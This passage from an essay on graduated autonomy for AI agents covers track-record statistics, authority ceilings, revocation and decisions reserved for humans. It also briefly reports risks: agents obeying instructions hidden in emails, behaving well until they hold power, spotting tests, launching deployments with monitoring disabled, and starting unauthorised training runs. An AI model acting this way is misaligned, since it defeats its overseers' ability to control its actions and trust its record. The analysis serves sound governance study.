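Requiring a perfect record would usually hold back a good agent, because even an agent with a true failure rate of only 2% has a 70% chance of at least one failure in 59 decisions. Allowing one failure in 93 decisions is fairer and supports the same 5% bound. But the company must choose between the two tests in advance, because an agent that can take the second test after failing the first will pass too often.

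The organisation can also use the evidence to set the limit. Suppose the board will accept an expected loss of up to $500,000 a year, the agent makes 20 decisions a year, and a serious failure loses the whole amount committed to that decision. After 12 clean decisions, when the upper bound on the failure rate is 22%, the limit should be about $110,000 per decision. After 59 clean decisions, it could rise to about $500,000, as long as larger decisions don't fail more often than smaller ones.

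#### A ceiling that success can't raise

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, argue that an organisation should let performance affect authority only if it also fixes a bound that no performance can move. In their model, people set a ceiling when they first give the agent authority. Below the ceiling, the agent's authority may shrink at any time but may grow only when it meets stated conditions. If *B* is the set of actions that the ceiling allows, the agent's authority at any moment is

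P = P(proposed) ∩ B

which means that it can use only those proposed powers that also fall within the ceiling. The manufacturer's agent might start with contracts of up to $50,000 and earn its way to $200,000, but only a new decision by the board could take it to $250,000.

The ceiling is needed because a good record is weak evidence of safety. It shows that an agent is competent, but an agent that buys conveyors well may still follow a malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's email. The agent may also produce the evidence itself, since its work often generates the test results, error counts and logs. Zhang and Zhang say that the ceiling is then the only security guarantee. A company should therefore set the ceiling at an amount it could afford to lose tomorrow, and base any tighter guarantee on something the agent can't produce, such as an outside evaluation or a person's fresh signature.

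Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't exceed its ceiling however much it changes. The proof assumes that separate software checks every action correctly and that the agent can't alter that software, and real systems may not meet those assumptions.

#### When conditions change

Evidence can go out of date even if the agent stays the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that was given its authority on the basis of tests in calm markets. When markets become turbulent, those results no longer apply, even though they are still accurate. The system might then cut the agent's trading limits, require a person to approve each trade, or let the agent only make recommendations. It can restore the agent's authority once new evidence supports doing so. For the manufacturer, a new tariff that doubles equipment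 prices would be a reason to narrow the agent's limits before anything has gone wrong.

Shajari also covers decisions already under way. Suppose the manufacturer's agent gets clearance for an $80,000 order on Monday, and the company cuts its limit to $50,000 on Tuesday. If the order goes out on Wednesday under Monday's clearance, the cut has not worked. In Shajari's design, each clearance carries the version number current when it was issued. The number changes whenever the agent's authority changes, and the software rejects an order with an old number. Shajari has tested the design only with a simulated broker, but the principle is simple enough for any payment system to adopt.

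#### When the model changes

Replacing the model is the most common reason to reconsider an agent's authority. In Zhang and Zhang's scheme, the original grant of authority lists the kinds of change that leave it in force. Any other change suspends the agent's authority before its next action, however small. The list may or may not include a new model, a new tool, rewritten instructions, a new assistant agent or a new phase of work. A new phase matters because an agent that moves from drafting contracts to signing them can do more harm, even if the agent itself hasn't changed.

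The manufacturer might let the agent keep its authority after a minor software fix, but return it to its starting limits when the developer replaces the model. Existing contracts would continue under a manager's supervision. The new model would work through a fixed set of old proposals, including some with planted flaws, and plan alongside people for a month or two. If it did as well as its predecessor, it could quickly regain authority over stock orders, where results arrive every week.

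The model could not regain authority over 18-month commitments in the same way, because its successors will probably arrive before the first of those commitments shows a result. A company that waits for results before trusting a model with such decisions could wait indefinitely. It has to base any authority it gives the agent on the ceiling, the early measures and its own ability to reverse the decision.

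### Do small decisions predict large ones?

The most serious objection to graduated autonomy is that an agent may handle a thousand small decisions well and still make a disastrous large one. Large decisions require different skills, such as judging how competitors will respond over two years, and create different incentives. An agent that wanted more authority would do best to behave well until it had a significant amount, and until then its record would look exactly like an honest agent's. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, and a $500 decision may look like a test.

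Companies promote people despite facing the same problem, but a manager who moves from a small budget to a large one still has a career, a reputation and professional duties to protect. Shajari points out that agents have no equivalent restraints, so the comparison with promotion is only partly reassuring.

A company can use graduated autonomy without assuming that an agent's small decisions predict its large ones. Good results with $20,000 orders can justify checking such orders less, or raising the limit to $40,000 and starting a new track record there. At every step, the limit caps what the company loses if the agent's behaviour changes. The company can also test for such a change by giving the agent the same simulated decision at $20,000, $200,000 and $20 million. If the agent becomes bolder or less candid as the sums grow, its record on small orders is a poor guide to how it will handle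 large ones. If it behaves the same, that is only mildly reassuring, because it may have recognised the simulation.

This reply works for decisions that come in many sizes and happen often, such as purchasing, but not for decisions with no intermediate steps. For example, a company closes its main factory once, and no series of smaller closures will show how well an agent would make that decision.

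## Should some decisions always stay with humans?

Even if an organisation can't test how well an agent would make a rare decision, it can choose in advance who will make it. Some people want organisations to keep a fixed list of decisions that humans would make however capable agents become.

Two arguments for keeping a list of decisions reserved for people are that a wrong decision could do severe damage and that the damage could be hard to reverse. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to disclose which go/no-go decisions they reserve for people, and they focus on decisions that carry either risk. A decision can carry one risk without the other. A retailer that orders the wrong Christmas stock may lose half a year's profit but can order better next year. If it signs away the rights to its brand name, it may lose little at first but never get the rights back.

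Another argument is about legitimacy. Whether the people affected by a decision have good reason to accept it depends partly on who made it. If a town loses its largest employer, residents can demand an explanation from the directors, and shareholders can replace them. An agent might choose more wisely and explain its choice better, but it has no position to lose. This argument is weaker for companies than for governments, because workers and neighbours seldom elect directors.

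Finally, an agent might widen its own authority. A list of decisions reserved for humans is worthless if the agent can edit or bypass it. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers build tools to detect internal agents that start unauthorised training runs. The danger is greatest at AI companies, because an agent that controls training could pass its faults on to a more capable successor.

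### A list for an ordinary company

Pistillo and colleagues suggest decisions that an AI company might reserve. Here they are next to rough equivalents for the manufacturer:

| AI company | Manufacturer | Main reason to reserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a costly training run | Making any commitment that could bankrupt the company | Severity |
| Scaling up experiments | Extending a pilot to every site | Irreversibility |
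| Choosing the version of a model that later work will build on | Choosing the system that will hold all orders and accounts | Irreversibility |
| Deploying a model inside or outside the company | Launching a product that could injure people, or letting an agent control machinery | Severity |
| Approving or pausing work because of a risk assessment | Restarting a production line after an accident | Severity |
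| Retiring or replacing a model | Closing a site | Irreversibility and legitimacy |
| Weakening the oversight of agents | Raising an agent's limits or reducing its monitoring | The agent's own authority |

Anthropic has made commitments of the kind in the first row. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company owes about $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of them. Whoever signs such agreements settles much of the company's strategy for that period.

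The AI companies' list mainly covers safety, so the manufacturer should also reserve some decisions for humans for the sake of legitimacy. These include what the company is for, whether to sell it, and whether to make much of the workforce redundant. An agent can still prepare the figures for all of them.

Pistillo and colleagues also suggest that only humans decide whether to shut down agents or training runs. Applied strictly, this could be dangerous, because an automatic monitor might have to wait for a person to act while an agent did more damage. It would be better to let anyone, including the monitor, pause work that is safe to interrupt, but require a person's approval to restart it or end it for good.

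### Amdahl's law and the cost of waiting

Anthropic has hinted that it might adopt a list of decisions that need human approval. On 2 November 2026 it filed an amended S-1, the document a company submits to American regulators before selling shares to the public. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic wrote that it was considering "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents do more of its AI research, but it didn't name the decisions. The statement doesn't commit Anthropic to anything, and investors can't tell from it whether humans would have to approve releasing a new model or only buying more chips.

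The company also has reasons to keep any such list short. In the same filing, it told investors that each new version of Claude speeds up development of the next, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. In thezvi's reading of the October version, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless AI helps build its own successors.

Amdahl's law shows why human approval becomes more costly as agents get faster. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about computers that divide work among several processors. Applied to agents, if human steps take up a share *h* of a process and agents make the rest *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

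1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

However large *s* becomes, the result can't exceed 1/*h*. If human steps take 20% of the time, the limit is 1/0.2, or five. Here is a process that used to take 100 days, including 20 days of human review:

| Speed of the automated part | Total time | Overall speed-up | Share of time spent on human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 days | 1 | 20% |
| 10 times faster | 28 days | 3.6 | 71% |
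| 100 times faster | 20.8 days | 4.8 | 96% |
| Instant | 20 days | 5 | 100% |

Before automation, cutting ten days from review would have shortened the process by 10%. Once the agents are 100 times faster, the same cut shortens it by 48%. The reviewers have not slowed down, but they now appear to cause nearly all the delay.

That is a strong argument against having people approve everything, but a much weaker one against reserving a short list of decisions for them. Claude's sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time waiting for people, but much of that is probably for routine answers unrelated to reserved decisions. Suppose reserved decisions take only one of the 20 days of human work, and the company gives the other 19 days of work to agents that are 100 times faster. The process then takes about two days instead of 20.8. The remaining day of human work would still be half of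 the new total, so the pressure to remove it would continue.

The law also applies to steps that neither people nor agents can speed up. If the warehouse programme takes 78 weeks, with four spent on approvals and 68 on delivery and installation, removing the approvals would save only 5% of the time. Speed is therefore a much better reason to drop human approval in AI research than in most strategic decisions at an ordinary company.

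Competition makes the pressure worse, particularly between AI companies. They expect that once models help to build their successors, an early lead could become permanent, so a company that waits for human approval may fear never catching up. By contrast, a manufacturer that opens its warehouse a month late mostly loses a month's savings. AI companies might all prefer that everyone keep a list of decisions reserved for humans, yet each could gain by quietly dropping its own. This is a reason for a rule that binds every competitor, but it doesn't show that agents could safely make the reserved decisions. Thezvi reports a similar position in Anthropic's filing, where the company was unwilling to slow down alone but wanted the whole industry to slow down.

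### If agents come to decide better than people

The most serious objection to requiring human approval is that it could make people worse off. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational, or even unethical. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, arguing that if the cars are statistically safer than human drivers, people who insist on driving will cause deaths the cars would have prevented.

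Cars produce evidence quickly, because they make millions of similar journeys and a crash is obvious at once. A company has much less to go on when it closes a factory. Suppose human approval costs $1 million per decision on average, through delay and through good plans that people reject. A serious failure would lose $200 million, and the approvers would catch half of the failures. If *q* is the share of the agent's decisions that would fail seriously, approval is worth having when

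q × 0.5 × $200 million > $1 million

which means when *q* is above 1%. To show with 95% confidence that *q* is below 1%, the company would need 299 similar decisions in a row without a serious failure. Nobody closes 299 main factories, though companies could learn faster by pooling their results.

In this calculation, the value of approval also depends on how many failures the approvers catch. If they catch only 5%, approval is worthwhile only when the agent fails more than 10% of the time. A company with inattentive directors could then do better by letting a fairly good agent decide without approval, but improving the directors' reviews would be better still.

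*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, makes a different case for handing over decisions. Redwood expects that refusing to defer to AIs will become uncompetitive, and that people will be unable to control sufficiently capable systems anyway. It therefore treats almost complete deference, including on strategic decisions, as one of the main strategies for managing AI risk. If people do defer, Redwood proposes that they defer to systems only slightly more capable than automating safety research and strategy requires, and only if those systems are not scheming against them.

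Nobody can yet check that condition reliably. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish the models a company was using from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. An organisation that hands over its reserved decisions today would be relying on a property of the agent that it has no good way to confirm. Redwood's prediction may still come true, but that is a reason to develop better tests before people lose control rather than to give up control early.

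Other researchers think a list of decisions reserved for humans doesn't go far enough. Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. They define fully autonomous agents as those that can write and run their own code beyond the limits set for them. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the mistake by comparing separate warning systems.

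A ban on full autonomy has an advantage over a list of decisions reserved for humans, because an agent that can write code to get around its limits can also get around the list. The ban is less useful to a company whose agent stays within its limits but makes most of the decisions there. For example, the ban wouldn't tell the manufacturer whether its agent may close a site.

A third group would give agents more authority as evidence accumulates, as under graduated autonomy. That is sensible for decisions that people reserve because the consequences could be severe or irreversible. If hundreds of companies let agents extend pilots to new sites and the results are good, the manufacturer could take that item off its list. But no amount of success would show that an agent is entitled to choose the company's purpose, since success is measured against a purpose that someone has already chosen.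 A good record also can't justify letting an agent set its own limits, because the agent may have built that record to gain power. Those two decisions should stay with people permanently. The directors could reconsider the rest once a year, so that people decide which items to remove.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about a much bigger handover, that of society's future to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called doing this gradually a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He also said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

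Neither named Anthropic, but Mills reported in Axios on 25 November that their remarks were aimed at a view common inside the company. People familiar with internal discussions said some employees had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills also cited a February New York Times interview in which Amodei favoured handing life-critical decisions to AI. In other interviews, Amodei had said people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

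Amodei answered the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. In it, he compares government by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have always promised faster and better decisions. He doubts that promise, but thinks it would be wrong to give up self-government even if the promise were true. He considers automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, a separate question with no easy answers. Automation can save lives, but it may also destroy jobs too quickly, and people may prefer to do some things themselves.

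The post also accuses rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Axios stood by its report. Amodei defended an earlier remark about autonomous weapons but didn't mention the one about life-critical cases. The remark about life-critical cases fits the second half of the distinction better than the first.

Mills's account of opinion inside Anthropic comes from unnamed people and describes what some employees believe, not company policy. The rivals' statements are equally weak evidence of what their own companies do. All these companies could settle part of the argument by publishing the decisions they reserve for people. That would also show whether talk of human control affects how they work.

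### Can companies' decisions add up to governing society?

By Amodei's distinction, a manufacturer that lets an agent plan its warehouse is automating a task. But suppose 400 manufacturers use agents built on the same model, and an update makes that model slightly more likely to recommend robots. If each company replaces 40 workers within a year, 16,000 people lose their jobs. Each board may have examined its own plan carefully, but nobody decided on the total. This is the problem of the forty small contracts on a larger scale, and no company could catch it with its own list, because none sees the others' plans.

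Something similar happens without AI. Companies hire the same consultants and respond to the same interest rates, and their separate choices determine how many jobs a region has. Most people don't call this government, partly because a government can see what is happening and change the law. Companies' decisions come closer to governing society when the public can no longer understand or reverse the results. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Harari's quoted remarks offer no evidence for this prediction, but approvers losing their skills inside one company is a small example of how it could begin.

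The distinction is hardest to maintain for the companies that build AI. Letting Claude develop its own successor would automate a task inside one company, but the result could affect everyone. Amodei wrote that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. The Straits Times points out that he didn't say where the line should be.

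Keeping such decisions with humans doesn't give the public a say in them either. Thezvi explains that a single special share gives Anthropic's founders, as a group, 50.1% of the votes on ordinary company matters. A rule that a human must approve a model's release could leave the choice to a handful of people. If a decision that affects a whole society is reserved for humans for the sake of legitimacy, elected governments need some role in it.

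On 30 November, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact", an agreement among the G20 group of large economies that humans must always retain control over AI systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the plan and its four guardrails: people could tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and incidents, independent experts would check how developers manage the risks, and AI would serve the public good. Burnham was responding partly to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

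The compact could ease the competitive pressure on AI companies if it bound all of them, but so far it is only a proposal, and American support is uncertain. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The compact's first guardrail is also looser than a list of reserved decisions, because it would require only a human on the loop. But Burnham also told a committee of lawmakers, according to the Associated Press, that Britain would seek human control "at every level" of AI development. Negotiators could turn that into a list by writing down the levels and the decisions that belong to each. They would have to work quickly, because Burnham hopes that leaders will sign the compact in November 2027, and AI companies expect that agents could be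 running all of their research, including approvals, in 2027 or 2028.
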